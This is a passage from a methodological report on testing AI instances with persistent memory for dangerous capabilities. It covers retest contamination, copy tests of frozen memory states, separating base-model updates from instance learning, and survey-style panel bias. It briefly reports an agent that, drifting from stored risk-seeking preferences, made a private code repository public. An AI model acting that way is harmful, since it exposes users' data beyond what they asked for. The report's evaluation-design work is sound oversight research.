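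Another part of the experiment comes closer to that. Each of three conversation histories contained 12 facts that should change how the assistant helps the user, such as the user never having more than 15 minutes at a time, but the user never stated them as instructions. When the agent rewrote its memory, it acted on 64% of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53% in tasks of a different kind. When it didn't, it acted on 8% in both. Results varied widely between histories, with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points after rewriting.

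Zou prompted the model to keep anything surprising, new, or repeated, and to let one-off details fade. A capability test would probably look surprising next to a user's ordinary requests, and a panel repeats it. A product whose summarizer follows similar rules might therefore be more likely to keep a test than an ordinary conversation.

Summaries can also make an instance less accurate. Zou altered 40% of the messages before each nightly rewrite, in one version by inserting plausible wrong details. When an answer appeared in several messages and at least one of them remained intact, the agent answered correctly 40% of the time, compared with 75% accuracy with unaltered transcripts. Many capability tests use fictional scenarios, such as helping an invented employee with an invented budget. The summary could mix those details with the real user's, and the instance could then do worse at that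 user's work.

### Stored procedures and feedback

An agent can also save the steps it used to solve a test task, then load and follow them when a later request looks similar. This is the most likely route to real learning, because a procedure can be useful on tasks with different details.

Both benchmarks include Agent Workflow Memory, a system that works this way. In the interactive environments of Wei and colleagues, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate from 24% to 49%. On 30 math contest problems from 2024, the success rate fell from 17% (five problems) to 3% (one problem). Dong and colleagues found that on APIBench the system raised Qwen3-8B's score in the stream by 9.4 points but left its score on held-out tasks 2.8 points lower than without memory. Stored procedures seem to help where tasks share a fixed routine and can interfere elsewhere.

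Feedback influences which methods an agent reuses, even if the tester never reveals the answer, because a pass mark indicates that a method is worth keeping. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) started agents with empty memories and told them only whether each final answer was right. As the memories grew, task performance generally improved, but trustworthiness (including safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness) declined or fluctuated. Cheng and colleagues explain that a memory that keeps whatever scores well may also keep unreliable shortcuts.

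Storing failed attempts in memory can also lower later scores. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts alongside successful ones, the success rate of simple retrieval in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it stayed about the same in ALFWorld but fell from 46% to 27% in ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. A system that also reorganized and pruned its own memory was less affected.

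The difficulty of the first round may also matter. In another experiment, the success rate with retrieval in ALFWorld was 87% when harder tasks came first and 77% when easier tasks did. Wei and colleagues suggest that successful experience from hard tasks transfers better. A test for whether instances exceed a high threshold consists mainly of hard tasks, so instances that solve some of them could store unusually useful material.

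### Traces that reach untested instances

In a tenant with shared memory, testing one member's instance can change the information available to every other member's instance. Suppose a tester examines the agents of five people in a company of 200. If those agents save a procedure to a common library, the other 195 agents can load it. People who join the panel in the next round have never taken the test, but their instances may already contain traces of it.

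This weakens the earlier suggestion to keep the same tenants and draw new members each round. The new members' instances would be less affected by their own history with the test, but they would still share the traces left by their colleagues' tests. The largest tenants are the most exposed because the tester includes them in every round. Fresh samples also only partly solve the problem if they come from the same tenants.

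Not all workplace memory spreads this way. Anthropic says each member of an organization has separate entries in Claude's chat memory, which the organization's owners can't view or edit. A system such as Engram's, which aims to put a team's knowledge into model weights, could be retrained on material that included the test and spread a trace of it then.

If a provider included logged tests in the training data for its next base model, they would affect the whole fleet once that model replaced the old one. A round with 2,000 instances could add 2,000 conversations about the same few tasks to the logs. If the next model learned those tasks, scores would rise in both a panel and a fresh sample, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. By default, it doesn't train on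 content from its business, enterprise and education products.

### Changes in unrelated behaviour

A test can also leave an apparent user preference in an instance's memory. Suppose the test prompt tells an agent to work quickly and never ask for confirmation. If the memory records this as something the user wants, it may affect unrelated tasks.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemDrift, a benchmark for this kind of spillover. In each of its 105 scenarios, an agent calls a professional tool while its memory contains irrelevant personal habits, such as impatience or extreme thrift. In one scenario, a user who skims novels needs to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent chooses quick validation instead of comprehensive validation. In all eight models, important settings changed for the worse at a rate between 0.38 and 0.83 with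 such memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with equally irrelevant but neutral ones.

These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary between the memories and the tools. When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for another one, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They also found that memory systems often drop the personal context when storing a preference, so a remark about one situation becomes a general instruction. A request to hurry during a test could become a general instruction in the same way.

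The low rate for neutral memories suggests that a neutral trace would do little harm. Testers can therefore reduce this risk by keeping personality, urgency and attitudes to risk out of their prompts. This also matters to users, because in a trial with a real tool's interface, a preference for risk led the agent to make a private code repository public.

Facts about the user can also affect how a model reasons. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, asked four models 422 open-ended questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. They labelled each reasoning step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal experience, and compared the sequence of labels with and without a stored attribute such as the user's age, occupation or disability. Every category of attribute had a significant effect in every model, while meaningless additions such as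 extra punctuation did not. On one of two measures, the effects of the attributes ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B and from 0.35 to 0.49 in GPT-OSS-120B.

The final answers often remained plausible, and the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether capability rose or fell. But it is a reason not to introduce a fictional user in a live test, because if an assistant saved that profile, its later reasoning could change in ways that a pass-or-fail score might not detect.

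### From benchmarks to real users' instances

None of these studies measured contamination in a re-tested panel of real users' instances. Their figures would apply to such a panel only if the product kept similar traces, retrieved them in the next round and received similar feedback.

The amount of testing would also have to be comparable. In the two benchmarks, the memory contains a long stream of similar tasks, while a panel member might do ten test tasks a quarter among hundreds of ordinary conversations. That should make the instance less likely to learn a whole skill, but it may do little to prevent retrieval. If nothing else in the user's history resembles the test, a search for similar material could still find the earlier test tasks.

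The studies also measured time differently from a quarterly panel. Dong and colleagues counted memory updates, and Zou followed one agent for ten simulated nights. To apply their results to quarterly rounds, a tester would have to assume that traces of a test survive about three months of real use. The studies may also understate the effect, because a benchmark agent that receives only a success signal may improve less than an instance whose user discusses the correct answers with it afterwards.

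The findings of Dabas and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues would apply here only if the product saved something from the test as a preference or a fact about the user. Most of their experiments skipped this step by inserting the relevant information directly. But Dabas and colleagues also found drift when three memory systems had to store and retrieve the preferences themselves, so the step is plausible for preferences.

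Wei and colleagues found that smaller models benefited most from accumulated experience. Their main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind today's strongest models. A newer model might gain less because it can already do the tasks, or more because it writes better notes.

### Partial remedies for live testing

*Parallel forms* are tests with different items but the same intended content and difficulty. Using a new form each round removes the advantage of having seen the exact items. An instance can still benefit from methods it learned on similar items, and that benefit could be substantial if the tasks follow a fixed routine.

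The forms must also be equally difficult. In the example where every instance solves 43% of tasks, 2.0% of instances pass. If the second form were easier, so that every instance solved 45%, 2.7% would pass. The tester would record a rise of 0.7 percentage points even if the instances had not changed.

To offset any difference in difficulty between two test forms, the tester can randomly divide the panel in two. One half takes form A in round 1 and form B in round 2, and the other half takes them in the opposite order. If B is easier, the first half's measured change is too high and the second half's is too low by about the same amount, so the average is about right. In a business product, all instances in a tenant should take the same form in a given round, because shared memory could otherwise pass items between the halves.

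Withholding feedback is easy and removes the clearest signal of which methods worked. The tester should also keep the results from the user, who might mention them to the assistant. An agent may still discover that it succeeded, for example when its code runs correctly. Without any feedback, it may store failed attempts as readily as successful ones, which lowered later scores in some experiments by Wei and colleagues. Withholding feedback therefore makes a false rise in scores less likely but could increase the risk of a false fall.

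The tester could also use a chat mode that doesn't save to memory, but some of these modes turn off the memory the tester wants to examine. The main modes of this kind in ChatGPT and Claude differ on this point.

| Mode | Uses existing memory | Adds to memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalized | Yes | No, unless the user saves the chat |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalized | No | No, unless the user saves the chat |
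| Claude incognito chat | No | No |
| Claude chat with memory turned off | No | No, but later searches can find the chat |

The personalized mode suits a live test best. Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's temporary chats gained access to saved memories in late August 2026. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says these chats can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and that OpenAI doesn't train on them while they remain temporary. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. An outside service that receives data from the test may keep its own records for longer.

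A temporary chat may still behave differently from a regular one, so the tester should run both on a small group of instances outside the panel and compare the scores. ChatGPT also offers locked chats. OpenAI says the assistant can use regular memory in these chats, but new messages don't personalize other chats. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, the memory may draw on the whole conversation.

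Running a test in one of Claude's incognito chats prevents contamination but gives the wrong measurement. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* states that these chats don't use existing memory, although they can still use profile information such as personal preferences. They are also unavailable within projects, and in the new version of Claude they can't run code or create files. An instance that is capable only because of its memory would fail the test. Turning memory off for a single chat has the same drawback, and the transcript stays in the history, where later searches can find it.

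Coding agents may have no such mode. Classmethod's *Claude Secret Chat and Data Governance* notes that Claude Code has no equivalent of incognito chat. Claude Code's notes are files on the user's computer, so the tester could do a simple copy test by running the test on a duplicate of those files and then discarding the duplicate.

Deleting the traces of a live test is hard because one conversation can leave several. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat may leave a separate saved memory. OpenAI advises users to delete both and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deletion can take time to reach every part of the system, so a tester should do it soon after the round. In the current version of Claude, deleting a conversation also leaves the related memory entries in place, and the user has to remove them individually. Anthropic says that in the older version, the summary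 drops deleted conversations within 24 hours.

The tester also needs to know what the test added. Comparing the memory before and after the test would show new entries, but an existing entry might now combine test material with the user's own information. Deleting that entry would then remove something the user needs and could make the instance less capable. In a company, each member would have to help remove the test material, because the owners can't edit members' Claude memories.

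Asking the assistant to forget the test is less reliable than deleting the records. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) treat selective forgetting, the ability to revise or remove outdated information, as a separate memory skill. They test it by giving agents a long series of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and asking questions that require the newer version. None of the methods they examined mastered all four memory skills in their benchmark.

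Longer gaps between rounds give an instance more time to lose its record of the earlier test or make it harder to retrieve. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally increased with the number of later memory updates. Agents that could see only their most recent tasks sometimes did worse on older ones once they could no longer see them. But Zou found no decline in recall between one and ten nights, so waiting a few extra days may not help much.

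The amount an instance is used between rounds probably matters more than the time that passes. Suppose a test adds ten conversations to an instance's history. A heavy user who has 30 conversations a day adds about 2,700 more in a quarter, so the test makes up 0.4% of the new material. A light user who has two a week adds 26, and the test makes up 28%. In the earlier example, light users own most of the instances below the threshold, which are the only ones that can produce a false rise. A longer gap therefore helps least with the group that could contribute most to a false rise. It also gives more panel members time to leave and weakens the correlation between rounds that makes retesting worthwhile.

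## Testing copies instead of live instances

In a *copy test*, the tester duplicates an AI instance's stored state, tests the duplicate and then discards it. Survey researchers have no equivalent for human respondents. Because the user's own instance never takes the test, it has no memory of it in the next round. The tester therefore keeps the precision of a panel and avoids most retest contamination. Users can still leave the panel or refuse to take part, and the results are useful only if the duplicate behaves like the original.

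### The procedure

1. Freeze the instance's stored state and record the time.
2. Restore it as a separate copy with the same base model, retrieval settings and tools.
3. Block the copy from writing to the original memory or to any store that other instances share.
4. Run the test on the copy.
5. Delete the copy and everything it stored during the test.
6. Check that the test has not changed the original.

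Several developer tools already support the freezing step. Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* describes a file format that holds an agent's message history, instructions, memory, tool code and model settings. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can save a snapshot of an agent and load it into a new one. Zep's *Cloning Graphs* explains how to copy one user's memory for testing. Zep returns the copy's identifier before it finishes copying the data, so a tester who starts too early would examine an incomplete memory.

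The tester should freeze the whole panel within a short period, because a memory store can change even when nobody is using it. For example, developers using Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* can set memories to expire automatically. The tester should turn expiry off in the copies. If the tester runs a copy months later, its clock should show the date it was frozen, or the assistant may treat notes about next week's deadline as out of date.

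A copy needs the original's retrieval settings as well as the text of its memories, because those settings determine which memories reach the model. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) compared two ways of filtering retrieved memories with passing them on unchanged. Filtering reduced the overall failure rate on four kinds of task by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but the model also missed more opportunities to use relevant preferences. A copy with the same memories but a different filter could therefore score differently from the original.

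An incomplete copy can score too low or too high. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports a slide-editing task on which an agent scored 0.40 without memory and 0.80 with a frozen memory. This is a single example with one run per condition, but it shows what a copy might lose. In one of Liu and Ding's tasks, a stored claim contradicted the evidence given to the model. The model followed the claim in 91.7% of cases when it received the memories unchanged and in none when it had no memory. A copy that lost those memories would look more capable than the original.

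For a coding agent, the state may also include installed software, a database or a running service. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes copying the agent's complete working environment, which preserves progress that would be lost by copying only the code or the conversation.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how developers can attach a memory store to a session as read-only, so that the file system rejects any attempt to change it. The default allows writing, and changes made in one session appear in every other session that shares the store. A tester who forgot to change the default could spread test notes to every agent that uses the store.

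The tester can start a new copy for each task, as Letta's evaluation software does, so one task can't affect the next. Copies also make it safer to retest the instances that pass, because nothing carries over from the first run. Two copies of the same frozen state start with identical memories, so differences between their scores show how much scores vary by chance.

A copied environment may already contain the result that a test task asks for. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found that agents in early trials sometimes issued a refund before the task that called for it, so that task appeared solved from the start. They now count a success only if the required change happens during the task. Under this rule, 22 of 9,940 test episodes count as failures because the required result was in place when they began. A capability tester could instead reset or replace such tasks.

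For the final check, Anthropic provides a hash for each memory, a short code that changes if the text changes. The user may have kept working during the test, so a changed hash doesn't prove that the test altered anything. The version history is more informative because it records which session made each change. If a test session wrote to the original, the tester can retrieve the earlier text and put it back, but this would also undo anything the user had since added to that memory.

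### Read-only copies and learning copies

A *read-only copy* can use everything the instance had stored when the tester froze it but can't store anything new. A *learning copy* can also store new material during the test. The two can get different scores from the same frozen state, so the tester has to decide which capability to track.

| Type of copy | What it can store | What its score measures |
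|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | What the instance could already do when frozen |
| Learning, replaced after each task | Notes on the current task | The same, including tasks that require taking notes |
| Learning, kept for the whole test | Notes on every task so far | How well the instance does as it gains practice on the test |

Researchers who study agent memory often use read-only tests. *EvoDisco* (2026) lets an agent build a memory over a series of tasks, then tests it on new tasks with retrieval on and all changes to the memory switched off. *ManimAgent* (2026) in effect uses a copy-test panel with one member and four rounds. It ran a fixed set of tasks on frozen snapshots of one agent's memory, taken when the memory held 0, 50, 100 and 200 records. The paper presents this experiment as its main evidence of improvement because the order of the tasks can't affect the comparison.

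Other benchmarks measure learning deliberately. Part of *EvoMemBench* (2026) gives an agent information in stages and requires it to update its memory as it goes, which a read-only copy could not do. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps. It restores the phone from a snapshot between runs but can let the agent keep its memory over several attempts at a task, so a better second attempt reflects what the agent learned rather than changes the first attempt left on the phone.

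Scores from the two types of copy don't belong in the same series. In the earlier example, every instance solves 43% of tasks, and 2.0% of instances reach the threshold of eight out of ten by chance. If learning copies solved 43% of the first five tasks and 53% of the last five, 4.1% of them would reach it. The reported exceedance share would roughly double even though the frozen states were the same.

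Read-only copies are the better default for tracking the exceedance share. Testing them can underestimate agents that normally keep notes during a long task, because the file system would reject those notes. For stores that are nearly full, Anthropic recommends attaching the old store as read-only and adding an empty one for new material. A tester could do the same with each copy to avoid this problem, and delete the new store after every task. It is also worth testing learning copies separately on part of the sample if the tester wants to know how quickly instances could become dangerous with practice.

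A copy can learn even if the text of its memories stays fixed. *MemCast* (Tao, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a forecasting system that builds its memory from training data. During testing, the system doesn't change the content of any entry, because new content could carry information about the test data into the memory. But each entry also has a confidence score. Once the true outcome is known, the system raises the scores of the entries that contributed to its forecast, but only if that forecast was more accurate than a simple moving average.

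This separation keeps test material out of the stored text but doesn't make the memory read-only. When Tao and colleagues switched off the score updates, forecasting errors were consistently higher, so the outcomes of earlier test items had been improving later forecasts. That is useful in a working forecasting system, where true outcomes become known. A tester who wants a read-only copy would have to freeze confidence scores, usage counts and search rankings along with the text.

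### Separating model updates from changes in the instances

Providers often replace the base model between rounds, and an ordinary panel can't show how much of a rise came from the new model. A tester who has archived the first round's states can run them on the new model. Suppose these states score 2.0% on the old base model and 2.4% on the new one, and second-round states score 3.0% on the new one. The model update then accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the one-point rise, and changes in the instances account for the other 0.6.

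The split can depend on the order of the comparisons. If the old model is still available, the tester can also run the second-round states on it.

| | Old base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| **First-round states** | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| **Second-round states** | 2.5% | 3.0% |

In this example, the model update adds 0.4 points with the first-round states and 0.5 with the second-round states. The changes in the instances add 0.5 points on the old model and 0.6 on the new one. Neither cause alone accounts for the extra 0.1, which comes from the new model making better use of what the instances have learned. A tester could report both splits or average them, which gives 0.45 points for the model and 0.55 for the instances.

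The effect of an update is easier to measure than most changes in a fleet because both models run on the same states. Suppose the new model lifts 0.5% of the instances over the threshold and drops 0.1% below it. With 2,000 archived states and an error-free test, the standard error of the 0.4-point effect is 0.17 points, compared with 0.46 for two independent samples of that size. This comparison doesn't require a panel. A tester who draws fresh samples can archive each one and run it on the next model, although the remaining 0.6 points would then include the effect of users who joined or left.

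*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests one accumulated memory, unchanged, on several base models. Each model also runs with a neutral starting memory, using the same tools, tasks, budget and random seeds. On four models, adding the memory system before it had learned anything made no detectable difference, so the gains with the accumulated memory came from its content.

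Mishra and Mishra likewise varied the model that carries out the task while a single model handled the memory. A real update may replace both. The new model would then answer with the old notes at first but write its own from then on. If its notes are better, instances will keep improving for weeks after the update, and the example's 0.6 points from the instances would include that delayed gain. The effect could be large. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a summary that cut off old text with one written by a language model, success on customer-support tasks with updated facts rose from 0% to 100%. A jump this large partly reflects how crude the first summary was.

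A revised test calls for the same comparison. Suppose the base model stays the same but the tester replaces some tasks with harder ones. The first-round states score 2.0% on the old test and 1.5% on the revised one, and the second-round states score 2.1% on the revised one. The published share would rise by only 0.1 points, even though the instances improved by 0.6 points, because the harder tasks lowered scores by 0.5 points. The tester can regrade old transcripts if only the grader has changed, but has to run new tasks on the archived instances.

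If the model and the test both change, the tester can run the archived states on the new model with the old test and then with the revised test, so that each step changes only one thing. Archived states also let the tester extend a series backwards. If someone writes a test for a newly recognized danger in 2027, the tester can run it on states from 2026 to see whether the capability was already there.

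Rerunning some archived states without deliberately changing anything is also worthwhile. If the share moves by more than expected from chance, something outside the instances has changed, such as a website or service that the test relies on.

### What a copy can't include

Much of an instance's state may be stored where the tester can't copy it, such as in connected apps or on the user's devices. According to OpenAI, the memory summary ChatGPT shows its users may not include everything the assistant can use. Letta's export doesn't yet include archival memory, and it removes passwords and other secrets, so the copy can't log in to the services the original uses.

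Giving the copy the user's real credentials would be dangerous. Ding and colleagues give a partially completed purchase as an example of state an agent may carry between sessions. The original and its copy could each complete that purchase. The tester should connect copies to test accounts with the same permissions and similar data.

The tester can't copy some tenants' systems because their agents work with live customer databases or equipment. A simulated database would show whether the agent can use such a system, but not what it could do with the tenant's actual data and access. If only large tenants' systems can't be copied, leaving them out would distort the exceedance share. The tester could test those systems live and report the results separately.

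Export functions in consumer products are poor substitutes for a copy made by the provider. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells users to copy the text of their memories. When they paste it into a new account, Claude extracts the information it rates as important, may drop personal details unrelated to work and sometimes fails to incorporate the material. Anthropic also says that users can't import exported data into another personal account, and that exports by members of Team and Enterprise plans leave out the contents of uploaded files. An outside tester would therefore need the provider to make the copies.

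The software may treat even the provider's copy differently from the original. Zep, for instance, turns the copy of a user's memory into a shared graph that belongs to no user. Before relying on copies, the tester should compare them with live instances in a small group outside the panel.

### Consent, storage and retired models

A user may agree to a test without agreeing to let the tester archive a copy of the instance's memory. According to Anthropic, resetting Claude's memory permanently deletes it, but a tester's archived copy would still contain everything. The consent form should state how long the tester keeps copies and which later tests they may be used for. When a user withdraws or deletes the original memory, the tester should delete the archived copies too.

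Services for developers also limit how long old versions remain available. Anthropic may delete past versions of a memory after 30 days, and developers can erase the text of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* gives a default retention period of 365 days, but only 48 hours once someone has deleted the memory. A tester who runs quarterly rounds can't rely on these histories, so they have to export the states at each round, with the user's permission.

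Deletions shrink the set of archives just as attrition shrinks a panel, so the tester should compare the remaining archives' new scores with their own scores on the old model, not with the original sample's 2.0%.

Storing text is cheap. One of Anthropic's memory stores can hold 2,000 memories of 100 kilobytes each, or 200 megabytes, so 2,000 full stores would take up 400 gigabytes per round. The same number of complete working environments, at 20 gigabytes each, would take up 40 terabytes. The cost of running the tests may matter more, since every comparison with an archived state adds another run. Mishra and Mishra spent $42.57 on 23,440 episodes, but these were short tasks, mostly on small models. Tasks that take a leading model hours would cost far more.

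Letta's files record which model an agent used but don't contain the model. If the provider has retired it, nobody outside the company can run the archived state exactly as before. The tester can still separate the effect of the model update from the effect of changes in the instance, because they already have the old model's score from the first round and only need to run the archived state on the new model. But without the old model, they can't repeat the original measurement or check whether the result depends on the order in which the two changes are applied. The model that searches the memory needs the same care, because replacing it could change which notes the copy retrieves.

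The logs of a copy's test remain after the copy is deleted and could enter the training data for the next base model. The provider should label all traffic from copies and exclude it from training and from any background process that updates users' memories.

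## Using first-time instances to measure the panel's bias

In every round, a rotating panel contains some instances that have never taken the test and others that have. If the two groups differed only by chance, their exceedance shares would be about the same. A persistent gap means that earlier tests changed the retested instances, that the instances still in the panel differ from those that left, or both. Testers who have to use live instances can check for such a gap every round. Survey statisticians have made the same comparison for decades and have often found a gap.

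### Repeated interviews in human surveys

Each of the eight groups of households in the US Current Population Survey should represent the whole country. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that unemployment in the first half of 2014 was 7.5% among people in their first interview and 6.1% among those in their eighth, while the official rate was 6.5%. *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment* (Ahn and Hamilton, 2019) reports averages of 6.7% and 5.8% for July 2001 to December 2020. Statisticians call this pattern *rotation group bias*.

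Dropout seems to explain part of the bias. Krueger and colleagues found that the bias was larger in demographic groups that more often failed to respond, and that it grew as nonresponse rose. But it also appears among people who answered all eight interviews, so something besides dropout must contribute to it. From 1994 to 2014, their unemployment rate was 9.5% above its average in the first interview and 4.3% below it in the last.

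Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. Ahn and Hamilton think that unemployed people feel some stigma and engage less with each further interview. Krueger and colleagues doubt that repeated questions about job searches are the main cause, because they also found the bias among newly unemployed people who had not been asked those questions the month before. Canada's labour force survey has no such bias, and the bias in Britain's is less than half as large as in the American one. The size of the bias therefore depends on how a survey is run, so a tester can't reuse a correction from another survey or product.

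Krueger and colleagues do not determine which group gives the most accurate unemployment rate. In AI testing, first-time instances are the natural reference because almost none of the fleet has taken the test.

A capability test is probably most like a survey question that tests knowledge, and having answered such a question before has fairly consistent effects. The table compares people answering a question for the first time with people who had answered it in an earlier survey. The first two rows come from the Dutch surveys of Das and colleagues. The others come from Halpern-Manners's (2013) analysis of the US General Social Survey, *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*.

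| Question | First time | Asked before |
|---|---|---|
| Says they know what campylobacter is | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Has heard of a Dutch pensions foundation | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| Knows where radioactivity comes from | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| Knows whether antibiotics kill viruses | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Knows about the movement of continents | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| Knows whether electrons are smaller than atoms | 70.5% | 75.8% |

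Some people may have looked up the answer after the first interview. Das and colleagues found no such effect for salmonella, but about 97% of people already said they knew what it was, which left little room for improvement. They also found no significant effects on answers to questions about behaviour, attitudes or expectations.

The American evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Halpern-Manners compared answers to 297 questions and found 35 differences that were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 15. After correction for the number of comparisons, ten remained significant, and none of the four science questions was among them. The differences on those four questions are all in the same direction, though, which is some evidence of a real effect.

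Other studies found little effect. *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020) combined 154 estimates from 19 reports on sensitive questions, such as those about drug use. The average effect was very small and not statistically significant, although some studies found sizeable effects in either direction. The number of earlier interviews made almost no difference, but effects were weaker when more time had passed between interviews. About half of the estimates came from people with only one earlier interview, so the data provide little evidence about long panels.

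Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes a randomized experiment. After a survey about news in November 2019, 1,000 panel members were asked nothing more about the subject for 11 months, while 10,855 others were invited to six more surveys about it. At the end, 57% of the first group and 50% of the second said they followed government and current affairs most of the time. Pew thinks the second group had probably become more honest, and it found no evidence in the experiment that repeated surveys had made people more politically engaged. A separate comparison of long-standing and newer members did suggest that joining the panel led a few people to register to vote.

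These results don't predict the size of the effect in AI instances, but the human studies suggest that testers should worry more about tests of knowledge and skill than about questions on preferences, and that they need first-time instances in every round. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, had no independent fresh samples, so it could only compare people who had completed different numbers of surveys. People who stay for 23 surveys may differ from recent recruits in ways unrelated to practice.

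### Separating contamination from dropout

Suppose that in round 2, 3.4% of the retested instances and 3.0% of a first-time sample are above the threshold. For now, assume that no users have joined the product and ignore sampling error. Let $R$ be the share among the retested instances and $F$ the share among the first-time ones. Das and colleagues split the gap using a third share, $U$, which is what the retested instances would have scored if nobody had tested them before:

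$$R-F=(R-U)+(U-F).$$

The first bracketed term is contamination, and the second is the effect of selective dropout. But nobody observes $U$, because every instance still in the panel has already taken the test.

The data still limit what $U$ can be. If 80% of the panel remains, $U$ is at most 3.0% divided by 0.8, or 3.75%, which it reaches when every instance that would be above the threshold without a test is in that 80%. If all of those instances have left, $U$ is zero. Contamination is therefore between −0.35 and +3.4 percentage points, so the tester can't tell whether earlier tests raised or lowered the share. If more than about 88% of the panel had remained, the tester could conclude from the same gap that they raised it.

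Retention made the same difference in the Dutch surveys. In the pensions survey, only 10.7% of people dropped out, and the limits on the effect of the earlier interview were 3.9 and 15.9 points, significantly above zero. In the campylobacter survey, 18.8% dropped out, the limits were 1.1 and 24.3 points, and the lower limit was not significantly different from zero.

If the tester assumes that dropout distorts the share equally in both rounds, they get a single figure for contamination. Suppose 2.0% of the whole panel was above the threshold in round 1, compared with 2.2% of the instances that stayed for round 2. Dropout then accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.4-point gap, and contamination for the other 0.2. Das and colleagues made the same assumption and attributed 5.9 of the 6.2 points for campylobacter, and all 5.2 points for the pensions foundation, to the earlier interview.

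*Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) dealt with dropout by comparing only people who stayed for at least two surveys. In the 2008 survey, it compared people who had first taken part in 2006 with people who were new in 2008 and came back in 2010. As a check, it compared the two groups on 19 questions that nobody had been asked before and found no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, the method works with any rotating panel that has at least three rounds of data. An AI tester could use it too, but would have to wait a round to find out which of the new instances stay.

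The tester could also add a few tasks that the earlier test could not have helped with. If retested and first-time instances differ on those tasks too, the two groups probably weren't comparable to begin with.

Unlike survey researchers, AI providers have usage logs for the whole fleet, so they can exclude accounts opened after round 1 and compare the rest within groups with similar use. In the earlier example of selective dropout, no instance had changed, but 2.6% of the remaining panel was above the threshold, compared with 2.0% of the fleet. The gap disappears when the tester compares heavy and light users separately, because 9% of heavy users and 0.25% of light users are above the threshold in both samples.

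The provider should measure use before the first test. A later measurement could count the test conversations as use, and the test might lead some users to use their assistant more by drawing their attention to it. Matching on later use would then hide part of the effect the tester is looking for.

A random reserve can correct for reasons for leaving that don't appear in the logs, which matching can't do. The tester recruits 2,000 instances with their owners' consent, tests a random half in round 1 and leaves the other half untested until round 2. Both halves then lose members for the same reasons, unless the test itself drives users away. The drawback is that the tester has to recruit 1,000 instances one round before getting any results from them.

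### How small a bias the comparison can detect

With 1,000 retested and 1,000 first-time instances and a share near 3%, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.03\times0.97}{1{,}000}}\approx0.76\text{ percentage points}.$$

A bias of 0.4 points would considerably distort the invented fleet's one-point rise, but it is only about half of this standard error. The tester would detect it in a single round about 8% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 30,000 instances in each group. A small or even negative gap in one round therefore doesn't show that the panel is unbiased.

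Averaging the gap over many rounds reduces the standard error. If the rounds were independent, it would fall to 0.19 points after 16 rounds, or four years of quarterly rounds. A 0.4-point bias would then be just over two standard errors, and the chance of detecting it would still be only about 55%. Reaching 80% would take about 30 rounds.

Real rounds are dependent, and the rotation pattern determines whether that dependence helps. If each instance stays for two rounds, the same group is first-time in one round and retested in the next. A group that happens to contain too many capable instances makes the gap too small in its first round and too large in its second, so the errors partly cancel. If the correlation between an instance's scores is 0.6, as in the invented fleet, the standard error falls to 0.19 points after only eight rounds.

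The dependence is a bigger problem in a split panel, which tests the same 1,000 instances every round alongside 1,000 new ones. If the fixed half contains too many capable instances, the gap between the halves is too large in every round. If the correlation stays at 0.6 however far apart the rounds are, the standard error is still 0.45 points after 16 rounds and cannot fall below 0.42, so adding rounds would never reliably reveal a bias of 0.4 points. The tester could reduce the problem by subtracting the gap in round 1, when both halves were new to the test, from later gaps.

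Comparing instances with similar use removes bias but adds little precision. In the example with heavy and light users, the difference between the two groups accounts for only about 6% of the variance in whether an instance is above the threshold. The rest comes from differences between instances within each group.

### A sharper experiment with two copies

The tester can compare an instance with itself by freezing its state before it has ever taken the test and making two copies. One copy takes last round's test in an ordinary saved chat, and any background process that summarizes conversations runs as usual. The other has an unrelated conversation of similar length, so both gain a similar amount of new material. Both then take the current test as read-only copies, and any systematic difference between their results comes from traces of the earlier test.

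Suppose 0.5% of instances are above the threshold only with the traces and 0.1% only without them. The traces then raise the share by 0.4 points. The variance formula for a fixed panel applies here, with these two percentages in place of the gross flows. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is

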